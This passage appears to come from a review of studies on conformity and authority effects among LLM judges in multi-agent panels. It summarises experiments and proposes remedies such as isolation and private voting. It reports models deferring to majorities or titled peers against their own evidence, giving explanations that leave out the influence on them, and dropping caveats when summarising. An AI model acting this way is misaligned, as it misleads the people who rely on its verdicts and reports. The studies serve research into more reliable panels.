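| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.5 | 72.4 | 79.3 | 70.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.9 | 83.5 | 90.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 55.4 | 74.9 | 52.4 |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 93.7 | 93.6 | 92.0 | 91.6 |
| Mean | 84.9 | 73.1 | 82.2 | 71.9 |

The request to fit in had a large effect on some models, especially Llama, and almost none on Kimi, while DeepSeek conformed more without the request. YS concludes that conformity arises from the interaction itself, because most objectors still kept quiet when the prompt contained neither element.

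The test does not support so strong a conclusion. Even the shortest prompt described who had endorsed the policy. In a published example, a residents' association president had backed a ban on petrol leaf blowers, and the description added that opponents could look anti-environment. The count also includes neutral statements, so an objector who did not object in a contribution of two or three sentences counted as conforming. As in the fruit vote that Bito and colleagues staged, the prompts assigned the agents' private views, so the agents had no evidence of their own to defend.

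YS also asked the objectors afterwards to estimate what share of the group privately opposed the policy. The true figure was 80%, but the average estimate was 66% for GPT-4o-mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7. The agents had apparently assumed that the others' public statements matched their private views. A developer who takes the final votes of a panel that has conferred as its members' own views makes the same assumption.

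Groupthink is therefore a reasonable name for what happens when a panel's agreement grows, objections are missing and accuracy does not improve. The experiments give much less support for applying the usual explanation of groupthink in humans to these panels.

### Group size and tipping points

Enlarging a panel may not add enough dissenters to resist a mistaken majority. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, going from three judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy under any procedure. YS also found no trend when varying the number of GPT-4o-mini agents from 10 to 40.

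*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how agents chose between two opinions in groups of 20 to 500, using Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. As groups grew, the majority's influence on agents' choices stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the effect of the model's own bias towards one opinion tended to shrink.

The study describes these choices with a model from physics, originally developed for magnets. In its simplest form, let m be the share of agents that favour approval minus the share that favour refusal. If agents keep reconsidering, m moves towards

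tanh(βm + h)

where β is the strength of the majority's pull, h is the agents' own bias, and tanh is a function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. Suppose the agents have no bias, so h = 0, and 60% favour approval, so m = 0.2. If β is 0.8, the formula gives 0.16, and the lead keeps shrinking until the group is evenly split. If β is 1.5, it gives 0.29, and the lead keeps growing until about 93% of the agents favour approval. The tipping point is β = 1. Above it, a small accidental lead can become a near-consensus.

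A weak bias towards the right answer doesn't necessarily prevent this. With β = 1.5 and a slight bias towards approval (h = 0.05), agents that start evenly split drift towards approval. But if a large majority favours refusal at the start, the group settles with about 92% for refusal. A group's stable verdict can therefore be the opposite of what its members would tend to say alone.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, a 2026 conference paper, applies similar reasoning to debates and predicts that a group will lock into a biased verdict once conformity passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the models' initial bias and the randomness of their output. Controlled experiments were consistent with the prediction, although in groups of limited size the change is gradual rather than sudden. Mixing different agents made it even more gradual. The pattern also appeared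 when models judged other models' work.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that the effect of group size depends on the model and isn't a steady rise or fall. They also found that interaction can strengthen individual agents' biases, reverse them or create new ones. Their agents played a simple coordination game, where the goal is to match the others, so the findings may not carry over to judges that are supposed to find the truth. Still, testing a model alone, or in a panel of one size, may not show how it behaves in a panel of another size.

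Most review panels have only a few judges and a few rounds, so formulas for large groups are a rough guide at best. With three judges, one changed vote can make a split verdict unanimous.

### Role panels that grow more alike

Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied panels much like the one for the payment service. One copy of a model wrote a program, and four more reviewed it under personas for security, efficiency, correctness and readability. Each reviewer rated the code's readiness for deployment from 1 to 5. The first copy then revised the program, and the cycle ran for five rounds. The researchers built similar panels to assess job applicants and research papers. The panels for research papers used the three specialist roles from Sahu and colleagues' system.

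In all three tasks, the reviewers' scores became more alike, drifted towards one end of the scale and changed less from round to round. In most settings, the variance between reviewers fell by at least half. Ganesh and colleagues call these trends conformity, polarization and inertia, and treat the combination as homogenization.

Evidence of harm has to come from the results, because the trends alone don't prove that anything has gone wrong. If a program improves, competent reviewers will also give it higher scores, agree more and eventually stop changing their minds. The study also compares later rounds with earlier ones, so it can't separate the effect of reading other reviews from the effect of judging revised code.

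For code, the process reduced the overall rate of security vulnerabilities by up to half. But among programs that the panel considered ready to deploy, some kinds of vulnerability became more common over the rounds, even though a security persona was on the panel throughout. These included unsafe web redirects and log injection, which lets an attacker write false entries into a system's records. Ganesh and colleagues attribute the increase both to the code's author, which kept introducing these faults, and to reviewers that became overconfident.

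In the hiring panels, the researchers instructed one evaluator to favour stereotypical candidates for two rounds. The other evaluators' scores shifted in the same direction, and the bias remained after the researchers removed the instruction. In the paper-review panels, the gap between the scores of favoured and disfavoured research areas widened over the rounds, and the different models favoured many of the same areas.

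Ganesh and colleagues tried to remove these faults by running each panel ten times with different random seeds, which changed individual scores but left the same faults in place. Giving the roles to different models didn't remove them either. Discussion did raise accuracy in the mixed panels of Carro and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Average accuracy can rise because the models correct mistakes they don't share, even if they still miss the faults that all of them tend to miss.

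## Assigned seniority, expertise and group labels

Developers often give the judges on a panel unequal standing. In the payment panel, the title "senior engineer" may make the model that has it judge differently or become less likely to change its verdict, and the models that read its review may give that review more weight. Either effect could help the senior engineer's approval override the security reviewer's objection to the double charge. The extra weight would be justified only if the title made the model more accurate, and Basil and colleagues found that expert personas don't improve factual accuracy.

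### Titles in a debate

In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used ChatEval to pair a judge called "General Public" with a judge given one of nine titles. Judge, foreman and management stood for formal position; supervisor, leader and mentor for personal respect; and specialist, expert and attorney for expertise. The pair exchanged 12 messages about which of two pieces of writing was better, and the General Public judge spoke first. GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1 played both parts. The researchers chose a task with no definite right answer so that the judges wouldn't agree simply because both had found it. The results therefore show influence, but not whether it did any harm.

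They recorded the titled judge's verdict after its first message, then checked how often the General Public judge's verdict matched that first verdict at the start of the discussion and at three later points. The table shows how much agreement rose between the first message and the fourth, in percentage points, averaged over the three titles of each kind. FairEval and Topical-Chat are the two sets of texts.

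| Kind of title | GPT-4o, FairEval | GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | DeepSeek R1, FairEval | DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal position | 1.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Personal respect | 8.4 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| Expertise | 7.9 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 8.3 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that respect and expertise have more influence than formal position. This was true of GPT-4o, but DeepSeek R1 did not show this order, and on Topical-Chat the formal titles had the largest effect. DeepSeek's judges agreed on 78% to 93% of the texts at the start, which left little room for differences. A titled judge also had influence only when it preferred one text. GPT-4o's titled judges gave both texts the same score in 12% to 45% of cases, and the General Public judge did not move towards these ties.

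Two untitled judges may also converge, so the rises alone don't show that the titles mattered. In another experiment, the researchers took finished conversations between two General Public judges and changed only the second speaker's label. On FairEval, DeepSeek's untitled judges agreed on 93.8% of the texts at the start and 98.8% by the fourth message. When the second judge had a title, they agreed on 80.0% to 87.5% at the start and 96.3% to 100% by the fourth message, so the titles made little difference by then. GPT-4o's judges agreed less often when the second had a title. By the fourth message, its untitled judges agreed on 98.8% of the FairEval texts, compared with 62.5% when the second speaker was labelled a judge and 77.5% when labelled an attorney, though ties may account for some of the gap.

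The title therefore had its clearest effect on the judge that carried it, whose first verdict matched its partner's less often. Choi and colleagues infer that authority works because titled judges hold their position while the General Public judge is flexible, not because titled judges are more persuasive. This is plausible, but they recorded each titled judge's verdict only once, so they did not observe whether it held firm through the discussion. Initial agreement would also have fallen if the title had simply changed the judge's opinion.

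### Rank and self-interest

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tests the effect of rank more cleanly and on much newer models. Each model played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated a figure in a client's accounts, such as the amount to set aside for unpaid bills. A challenger then told the model that its estimate was too high or too low and asked it to reconsider, without giving a reason or new evidence. The challenger was the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow senior associate, a senior associate from another firm who was reviewing the audit's quality, or the client's chief financial officer.

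The table shows how much further the estimates moved than they did after a neutral request to confirm them, as a percentage of the gap between the client's figure and the one the audit team expected. A negative number means the estimate moved less than after the neutral request. The officer's figures are calculated from the published differences between challengers.

| Model | Partner | Peer | External reviewer | Client's finance officer |
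|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.4 | −2.8 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.1 | 3.3 | 3.8 | −0.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 11.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 0.3 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.1 | 9.2 | 12.3 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.9 | 32.4 | 56.5 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.2 | 12.4 | 29.7 | −6.0 |

The GPT-6 and Claude models ran at low reasoning effort here, and Gemma and Qwen ran with reasoning on. Wang also ran Sol at two other effort levels and Gemma and Qwen without reasoning, for 12 settings in all.

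The partner and the peer work for the same firm and differ mainly in rank, so comparing them is the best test of seniority. The partner moved the estimate significantly more than the peer did in six of the 12 settings. In Claude Sonnet 5.5, the partner's unsupported objection shifted the estimate by about a quarter of the gap, while the peer's had no effect. In Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, the partner's and peer's effects did not reliably differ. Rank therefore affects some models and not others, even among models from one company.

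The peer moved the estimate more than the finance officer in ten settings, although the difference was significant in only four. This doesn't necessarily mean that high rank counts for little, because the officer works for the client, which has an interest in the figure. The external reviewer has the same rank as the peer but comes from outside the firm and has no such interest. The reviewer did not move the estimate significantly less than the peer in any setting. Wang concludes that the models respond to whether a challenger has a stake in the outcome, not to whether the challenger belongs to the firm.

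The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 gave way almost only when the challenger wanted a more cautious estimate, while Sonnet, Haiku and Gemma gave way whether the challenger wanted more caution or less. If this carries over to code review, a senior engineer who pressed for approval would have little effect on some models and a large effect on others.

The written explanations did not reliably reveal the influence. When a model revised its estimate, it usually recalculated the figure from the case documents and mentioned the challenger less than half the time. A developer reading such an explanation would take it for the model's own reasoning.

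Wang had the partner remark that the model was the favourite for promotion, and the officer hint at a job with the client. These hints reduced movement towards the challenger by an average of 5.8 percentage points of the gap, compared with an irrelevant remark of similar length, so the models did not behave as if they wanted to please the partner. Praise may explain part of the reduction, because both hints praised the model and an earlier remark that expressed approval without offering anything also made models yield less.

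Wang's cases have no correct estimate, so the experiment can't show whether deference made the models less accurate. Some deference to a partner is also reasonable, because partners direct and review an associate's work. But the partner gave no reason for objecting, so the associate learned nothing about the accounts from the objection.

### Leaders and the range of ideas

A senior figure might also narrow what a group considers. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents running on one model discussed 20 research topics and wrote a proposal after each discussion. The researchers ran 50 discussions per topic and measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct proposals a collection contains.

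Groups of agents cast as first-year PhD students produced the widest range of proposals of five arrangements, scoring 8.08, and groups cast as experts from different fields produced the narrowest, scoring 4.65. The experts' proposals scored somewhat higher for quality (8.50 out of 10, compared with 7.88). Groups in which a senior expert led junior colleagues also produced a narrow range. Chen and colleagues suggest that the junior agents followed their leader instead of offering alternatives.

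Follow-up experiments by Chen and colleagues show that the word "senior" is not enough to reduce variety. When nobody led the discussion, groups of senior researchers produced slightly more varied proposals than groups of juniors, with average scores of 3.02 and 2.89. (These scores are lower because they measure variety within each topic.) The seniors also produced more variety in two other discussion procedures (3.13 to 2.24 and 2.67 to 2.20). Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces variety only when combined with hierarchy. But the interdisciplinary groups, which had the least variety of all, consisted of experts from different fields rather than a leader with followers, so it is uncertain whether hierarchy explains their result.

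Using different models was more promising. When DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each played one member, variety rose by 34% in the interdisciplinary groups and by 15% in the groups with a leader, although the 15% gain could be due to chance. In the junior groups, variety fell by 4% in a test on five topics but rose by about 24% in a test on all 20.

These scores compare the final proposals of separate discussions, not the views of members within one group. They don't measure whether judges err independently, and a research proposal can't be right or wrong the way a verdict on a code change can. A panel that has to think of possible faults could still miss some if its leader kept steering it to the same few.

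### Senior roles that combine other reviews

Many systems have the senior role read the other reviews and give the final verdict. In the payment panel, the senior engineer might receive two vague approvals and one detailed objection about the retry. It would approve the change if it counted votes, but might reject it if it weighed the reasons.

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as both area chair and program chair at a machine-learning conference. The area chair read a paper, its four reviews and the authors' reply, then recommended a decision. The program chair read the same material and the recommendation, then made the final decision. Three of the reviews were generic and argued against the conference's real decision on the paper. The fourth discussed specific parts of the paper and argued for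 the real decision.

The program chairs sided with the generic majority against the conference in 48% of decisions. Models that saw only the paper disagreed with the conference 31% of the time, so the reviews added about 17 percentage points on average. The effect varied greatly by model. The reviews made Claude Opus 5 no more likely to side with the majority, but raised the rate for GLM-5.3 by 47 points.

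Argument quality did affect the models' decisions. When two specific reviews opposed two generic ones, the chairs favoured the specific side more often than they would have after reading only the paper. But the number of reviews on each side could outweigh their quality. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, the chairs sided with the generic reviews in 28% of decisions when two generic reviews opposed one specific review, and in 62% when four did. Removing all the numerical scores from the reviews made little difference, so the chairs were not simply averaging scores.

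Adding another senior role provided almost no extra check. The program chair's decision matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. Both chairs were the same model and read the same documents, so they were likely to agree.

Xie and colleagues then listed the chairs' duties in the prompt, including a duty to override any recommendation that merely counted votes. The share of decisions that followed the generic majority fell to 28%, no higher than expected from the models' own reading of the papers. However, the list also made the chairs less likely to follow a good majority. When three specific reviews supported the conference's real decision, the chairs' agreement with them fell from 99% to 91%.

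Models in senior roles did much better when they could check a claim against a record. In another test, the models played judges ruling on real US Supreme Court cases, and one lawyer's argument misstated a procedural fact that the case file gave correctly. Only 2.9% of the rulings repeated the error, though some models may have remembered the cases from training instead of checking the file.

The models were less careful about passing on uncertainty. As chairs of British parliamentary inquiries, they cited claims that witnesses had qualified with two limitations, such as a small sample or a narrow period. They left out both limitations in 47% of these claims, and in 33% when the prompt listed their duties. The exact rates are doubtful, because three human annotators' estimates of the loss ranged from 14% to 85% in a sample of reports. A model acting as a senior engineer that summarised the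 payment reviews in this way could shorten "safe if the provider discards duplicate requests" to "safe".

None of these tests included the same task without a senior title. A judge without the title might have followed the majority just as often when asked to combine the reviews, so the results show how models behave in a senior role but don't isolate the effect of the title.

### The power to overrule

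The harm a senior reviewer can do depends on what the system allows it to change. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) applied two rules to identical reviews. One agent proposed a policy from a list of seven. The policy had to meet a requirement that protected one party, and the best policy was the one that met this requirement and best served everybody. A reviewer then recommended keeping or replacing the proposal.

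Under the broad rule, the reviewer's recommendation always took effect. Under the restricted rule, it took effect only if the reviewer correctly showed that the proposal broke the requirement and that the replacement met it. A program checked the figures. Ali tested two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, at temperature 0.

When the original proposal was already the best, the broad rule led to a worse policy in 85 of 96 cases for each model. The restricted rule necessarily prevented all of these errors, because it required a correct proof of a violation and these proposals had none. Both rules turned the same number of unacceptable proposals into the best policy. However, the restricted rule also blocked improvements to proposals that were acceptable but not the best. This loss was small on this task, because the reviewers found the best policy in only two of the 96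 such cases for Qwen and six for Mistral.

A task about choosing public projects within a budget gave a different balance. There, the broad rule spoiled 59.4% of the best proposals with Qwen as the reviewer and 40.6% with Mistral, but it turned 51.0% and 87.5% of the merely acceptable ones into the best choice. Suppose a share c of the acceptable proposals are already the best. The restricted rule then gives more best choices if

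c × share spoiled > (1 − c) × share improved

For Qwen, c must therefore be above 0.510/(0.594 + 0.510) = 46.2%, and for Mistral it must be above 68.3%. On the policy task, the thresholds are only 2.3% for Qwen and 6.6% for Mistral. As with the break-even condition for revised verdicts, a developer needs to know how good the original verdicts are before deciding how much power to give the reviewer.

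The reviewers may have replaced good proposals partly because the form asked them to recommend a policy, even though they could recommend the original. When Ali added an explicit option to keep the proposal, Qwen kept all 48 of the best proposals in the test, but Mistral replaced every one, so the option was not a reliable substitute for a rule that limits the reviewer's power.

Under a similar rule in the payment panel, the senior engineer could dismiss the security reviewer's objection only by supplying a test in which the retry produces a single charge. The rule would work less well for objections that no program can check, such as a complaint that the code will be hard to maintain.

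### Group membership

A group label can change a judge's influence even if it doesn't indicate rank or ability. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, 12 open models answered questions after seven other participants had all given the same wrong answer. With no group labels, the models switched from their own answer to the majority's in 13.3% of cases. The rate rose to 16.7% when the majority belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when it belonged to another group.

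These figures are averages over three kinds of label, which divided the participants into AI systems and humans, into model families, or into a blue group and a green group. The models resisted outsiders most when the labels were colours, changing only 4.2% of their answers, even though the colours had no meaning. Human majorities were an exception, as the models followed them about as often as they followed unlabelled majorities. This may be because training rewards deference to people or because the models already assumed that unlabelled participants were human.

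A single ally who gave the correct answer did not reliably help the models resist a wrong majority. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other group, the models followed the majority in 21.4% of cases, more often than with no ally. An ally from the majority's group made almost no difference. If the same pattern held on a panel divided into a security team and a product team, a correct objection from one team could make members of the other more likely to go along with their own team's mistake.

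Labels about trustworthiness had a larger effect than labels about group membership. Describing the majority as "safety-aligned" raised the share of answers that models abandoned to 19.6%, and describing it as not safety-aligned lowered the share to 6.2%. The majority was wrong in every trial, so the label did not make its answer any more likely to be right. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether models also reject correct answers from outsiders, although a model that simply distrusts outsiders probably would.

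Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these differences. The models then followed 6.7% of unlabelled majorities, 8.1% of majorities from their own group and 5.6% of those from another group. These averages did not differ significantly, though the coloured groups still had small effects.

Shared personas may also act as group labels. *LLMs Trust Their Own* cites research in which models agreed more often with peers that had a matching persona, and other research in which they adopted more wrong answers from sources with a similar identity. A reviewer introduced as an engineer might therefore agree more readily with another engineer than with an ethicist, even if the other engineer's reasons were no better.

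### Hiding the labels

The obvious remedy is to remove names and titles from reviews before other judges read them. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) measures the effect of doing this in TRUST, a system from Dietrich's own project that rates political statements. Three judges with critical, balanced and charitable roles score each statement on three scales from −2 to 2. If their scores differ enough, each judge reads the other two's scores, reasons and model names, and may revise its own scores.

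The table shows how far a judge moved, on average, towards the mean of the other two. For the hidden-names column, Dietrich removed the names of the judges' models and of the model that had checked the facts beforehand. The mixed panel had one judge on each of the three models.

| Panel | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.239 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.469 | 0.432 |
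| GPT-5.2 | 0.653 | 0.566 |
| Mixed | 0.391 | 0.422 |

Hiding the names reduced the movement by 0.03 to 0.09 in the three panels that used one model, and increased it by 0.03 in the mixed panel. When Dietrich hid only the judges' names and left the fact-checker's visible, the movement changed by less than 0.02 in every panel. He argues that partial anonymisation can conceal a real bias because the two sources of names have opposite effects that cancel.

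The data are too noisy to support this. None of the differences was statistically significant, and repeating a run under identical conditions could change the result by more than hiding the names did. With all names visible, for example, the Gemini panel's movement was 0.407 in one run and 0.469 in another. Dietrich treats the results only as estimates of direction.

Most of the movement in scores remained when the names were hidden, so the judges were mainly responding to something else, such as the scores and reasons. Some movement would probably have occurred without any contact, because a judge whose first score is unusually high by chance tends to give a lower one the next time. Hu and Qu's experiment also suggests that labels have a limited effect, because a wrong answer had most of its effect when it was attributed to no one, and attributing it to experts added comparatively little.

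Dietrich removed model names, not roles, so his results can't show what would happen if a panel hid the title "senior engineer". Removing the title from the review that others read would also leave it in the senior engineer's own prompt, where it could still affect that model's verdict. In the debates that Choi and colleagues studied, the clearest effect of a title was on the model that held it.

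Anonymity can also remove information that a judge should use. In Wang's experiment, the GPT-6 models and Claude Opus and Sonnet never lowered an estimate when the client's finance officer asked them to. If the request had been anonymous, they could not have known that it came from someone with an interest in the answer. In the payment panel, hiding the word "senior" would remove little useful information, but the other judges may need to know that an approval came from the model that wrote the code.

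## Instructions to judge independently, and actual isolation

The developer could protect the security reviewer's objection from the other two personas by adding a line to the security reviewer's prompt, such as "form your own view and don't defer to the other reviewers", or by running that reviewer in a separate context that never includes the other reviews. The instruction relies on the model to give less weight to verdicts that are still in its context. Isolation works even if the model follows instructions badly, because the other verdicts are absent. Removing names and titles from the reviews does not isolate the reviewer either, since the verdicts and reasons remain.

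### Four ways to arrange a panel

The simplest panel runs in one context, where a single prompt tells the model to review the change as a senior engineer, then as a security reviewer, then as a sceptic. The model writes all three reviews in one response, much as it did for the four dispositions in Bansal's experiment. When it starts the security review, the engineer's approval is already in the context, and an instruction to judge independently doesn't remove it. The approval might make another approval more likely, or it might lead the model to look for something different to say. Either way, the later verdicts depend on the earlier ones and on the order of the roles. None of the experiments described here compares this arrangement with separate contexts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

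A developer can instead give each persona its own context but pass verdicts between them. The developer then controls what each persona sees, but the personas can still influence one another. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) examines how one agent's susceptibility can grow into a cascade when later agents read its recommendation.

Even judges that use each other's verdicts sensibly lose some independence. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time when working alone. The first two vote alone, and the third adopts their verdict if they agree and otherwise votes on its own judgement. The majority is right 89.6% of the time, the same as if all three had worked alone. But the panel is unanimous on 68% of changes instead of 52%, and its unanimous verdicts are right 94.1% of the time instead of 98.5%.

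Another option is to record a private verdict from each judge before any sharing. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) uses such a protocol. Each agent first answers from search results that everyone has and documents that only it has found. In every later round, it gives a private answer and a public one, and decides whether to share one of its documents. The later private answers can show that an agent is publishing something other than its best estimate. But the agent has read the others' public answers by then, so only its opening answer is free of their influence. By storing the opening verdicts, a developer can also see which judges changed their verdicts, though not why, and doesn't need to examine the model's internal state as Ni and Zou did.

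With full isolation, the judges never see each other's output. Wu's paper-review tool works this way, running its reviewers in parallel and comparing their comments only after all have finished. Isolated judges still share the model, the text under review, and gaps in knowledge.

The reviewers in Wu's tool also start from identical processing of the paper. The tool saves money by putting the paper at the start of every prompt, before the reviewer's instructions, so that the provider can process the paper once and reuse the result. In a standard language model, later text can't alter how the model processed earlier text, so a persona can affect only what the model draws from the paper. Putting the persona first would let it affect how the model processes the paper too, but Wu didn't test whether this makes the reviewers' errors less alike.

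Isolating reviewers does not seem to remove the errors they share. In Qiu and Gill's first trials, adding a second isolated reviewer did not improve results, but the reviewers had no contrasting personas and the trials were too small to detect a modest benefit.

### Voting before and after reading other reports

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz et al., 2026) compared isolated judges with judges that first read one another's assessments. The judges were the agents of a failed system, all running on one model, and they had to identify which component had caused the failure. Each agent examined its log of the session, wrote a report on its own behaviour and the others', and then voted privately to accuse one component, several or none. In one condition, the agents had read only their own reports before voting. In another, they had also read a summary of all the reports, which listed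 each agent's suspects and the components that several agents had flagged.

The researchers used three sets of failures. One was 121 failures of small systems, with two to four agents, from an existing benchmark called Who&When. The other two came from RehabTeam, which simulates a children's rehabilitation clinic, and TradingAgents, which simulates a trading firm with 12 agents. The table gives percentages of cases.

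| System and model | Unanimous, alone | Unanimous, after reading | Right, alone | Right, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 57 | 55.4 | 57.9 |
| Who&When, GPT-OSS 120B | 23 | 69 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| Who&When, GPT-OSS 20B | 36 | 73 | 49.6 | 46.3 |
| RehabTeam, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39 | 69 | 63.3 | 58.0 |
| RehabTeam, GPT-OSS 120B | 10 | 62 | 46.7 | 44.7 |
| RehabTeam, GPT-OSS 20B | 31 | 79 | 30.7 | 32.0 |
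| TradingAgents, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 55 | 85.3 | 36.3 |
| TradingAgents, GPT-OSS 120B | 0 | 43 | 83.3 | 34.3 |
| TradingAgents, GPT-OSS 20B | 4 | 30 | 66.7 | 53.9 |

Unanimity rose in all nine rows, but accuracy did not rise significantly in any, and it fell significantly only on TradingAgents. With DeepSeek and GPT-OSS 120B on that system, about half of the joint verdicts went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right. On the other two systems, accuracy hardly changed, but agreement became a less reliable sign of it. With GPT-OSS 120B on Who&When, the agents were unanimous in 69% of cases and right in 49.6%, so at least 19% of the verdicts were unanimous and wrong.

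The collapse on TradingAgents stemmed from a data feed that contained financial results from after the simulated date. This error was unrelated to the faults that the researchers had planted, but most agents mentioned it in their reports. An agent that voted alone usually accused only its main suspect, which was the real culprit. After reading that many others had flagged the analyst that used the feed, it kept its own suspect and added the analyst. With GPT-OSS 120B, 82% of votes kept the culprit and added an innocent component.

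Suppose seven of the 12 agents accuse the culprit when voting alone. After reading the summary, those seven accuse both the culprit and the analyst, and the other five accuse the analyst. The culprit still has seven votes, but the analyst now has 12, so the joint verdict is wrong. The conformity is hard to see in any single vote because no agent has given up a correct view.

The agents voted privately in both conditions, so private voting doesn't restore independence if the voters have already read each other's assessments. Letting the agents question one another before voting didn't restore it either. Unanimity fell in eight of the nine rows, but accuracy on TradingAgents stayed 17 to 35 percentage points below that of isolated voting, and the questioning used four to six times as many tokens.

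A reviewer that lists concerns can hedge in this way, unlike one that can only approve or refuse. Suppose all three personas on the payment panel notice an outdated comment in the code, and only the security reviewer considers it too trivial to report. After reading the other reports, the security reviewer might list the comment alongside the double charge. A tool that ranked concerns by how many reviewers listed them would then put the comment first, with three votes, and the double charge last, with one.

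Dellibarda Varela and colleagues didn't test whether different wording could prevent the herding, but they suggest asking each agent for a single root cause, or leaving out the list of components that several agents had flagged. Their agents had different responsibilities and logs, so their judgements were probably more independent to begin with than those of three personas that read the same code.

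### BenchForm's two remedies

If an instruction could prevent harmful conformity, a panel could keep the benefits of discussion. Weng and colleagues tried two instructions on BenchForm, in which scripted agents answer before the model does.

The first, called an empowered persona, replaces the usual opening line about being a helpful assistant with "You are a thoughtful and independent thinker". It tells the model to check other answers against its own knowledge and to stay open to agreeing when they are correct. The second, a reflection prompt, comes after the model has answered. It tells the model to re-evaluate its answer from its own knowledge, to agree with others only if their reasoning fits sound evidence, and to put its independent judgement first. The scripted agents gave answers without reasons, so the model had no reasoning to assess.

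The table shows the independence rate, which is the share of questions the model answered correctly alone that it also got right in two harder conditions, one where a previously reliable group was wrong and one where a previously unreliable group was right.

| Model | No remedy | Empowered persona | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 28.6% | 40.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 57.6% | 68.6% | little change |
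| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 74.6% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.1% | 64.5% | higher |
| GLM-4-Plus | 51.0% | 70.9% | 73.5% |

The persona helped every model on this measure, but reflection had mixed effects. When a previously reliable group gave a wrong answer, reflection cut the share of right answers that Llama 3 70B lost, from 44.4% to 22.8%, but raised it for Qwen2 72B, from 30.5% to 45.0%. Qwen tended to drop its own answer and join the majority when it reconsidered. Reflection also gives a model a second attempt at the question, so some of the gains may come from that rather than from the instruction to judge independently.

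Weng and colleagues describe both remedies as preliminary and doubt that one prompt can suit every model. The prompt has to encourage critical thinking without making the model too suspicious, and some models are already too trusting while others, such as the Llama 3 series, are too suspicious.

The persona also made Llama 3.1 405B less likely to correct its errors when the group was right. Of the errors it had made alone, the model corrected 29.0% without the persona and 13.2% with it. The paper counts this as a reduction in conformity, although it acknowledges elsewhere that following a correct group can be useful.

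### The same remedies on newer models

Hussain and Nielbo measured this trade-off in August 2026, in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*. They tested 23 open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026, with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Resistance is the share of right answers that a model keeps when a unanimous group is wrong. Receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when a unanimous group is right. The table shows the change in each, in percentage points, on MMLU, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions without answer options.

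| Instruction | MMLU, Resistance | MMLU, Receptivity | GPQA, Resistance | GPQA, Receptivity | SimpleQA, Resistance | SimpleQA, Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowered persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 | +5.4 | −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 | +10.0 | −8.0 |
| Decide on the merits | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Reason step by step first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 | +5.9 | −7.3 |

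Hussain and Nielbo wrote the "decide on the merits" instruction to avoid favouring either side. It told the model to change its answer only if it could name a reason. The instruction had the same drawback as the BenchForm remedies.

Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the other judges are right. Suppose three independent judges are each right 80% of the time. Each judge is right while the other two are wrong on 3.2% of items, and wrong while the other two are right on 12.8%. If reflection had the same effect as on MMLU, it would save 0.25 percentage points of accuracy on the first group and lose 1.96 on the second. Each judge's final verdicts would be about 1.7 points less accurate, because a lone dissenter among judges this accurate is usually wrong. These figures would change if the judges tended to make the same errors.

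Reasoning before answering was the only method that sometimes improved both measures. On 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning raised Resistance by 7.2 points and Receptivity by 9.6. On the 37 subjects that depend mainly on recall, it changed neither significantly. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing part of the pattern, though a person who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

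These tests used scripted groups, one wording per instruction and a single response from each model. Because each model responded only once, the reflection prompt differed from the two-step version in BenchForm. Longer discussions might also give different results. Removing instructions that encourage conformity isn't a reliable remedy either, since most of the objectors in the experiment by YS kept quiet even without those instructions.

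### What an instruction to be independent can't change

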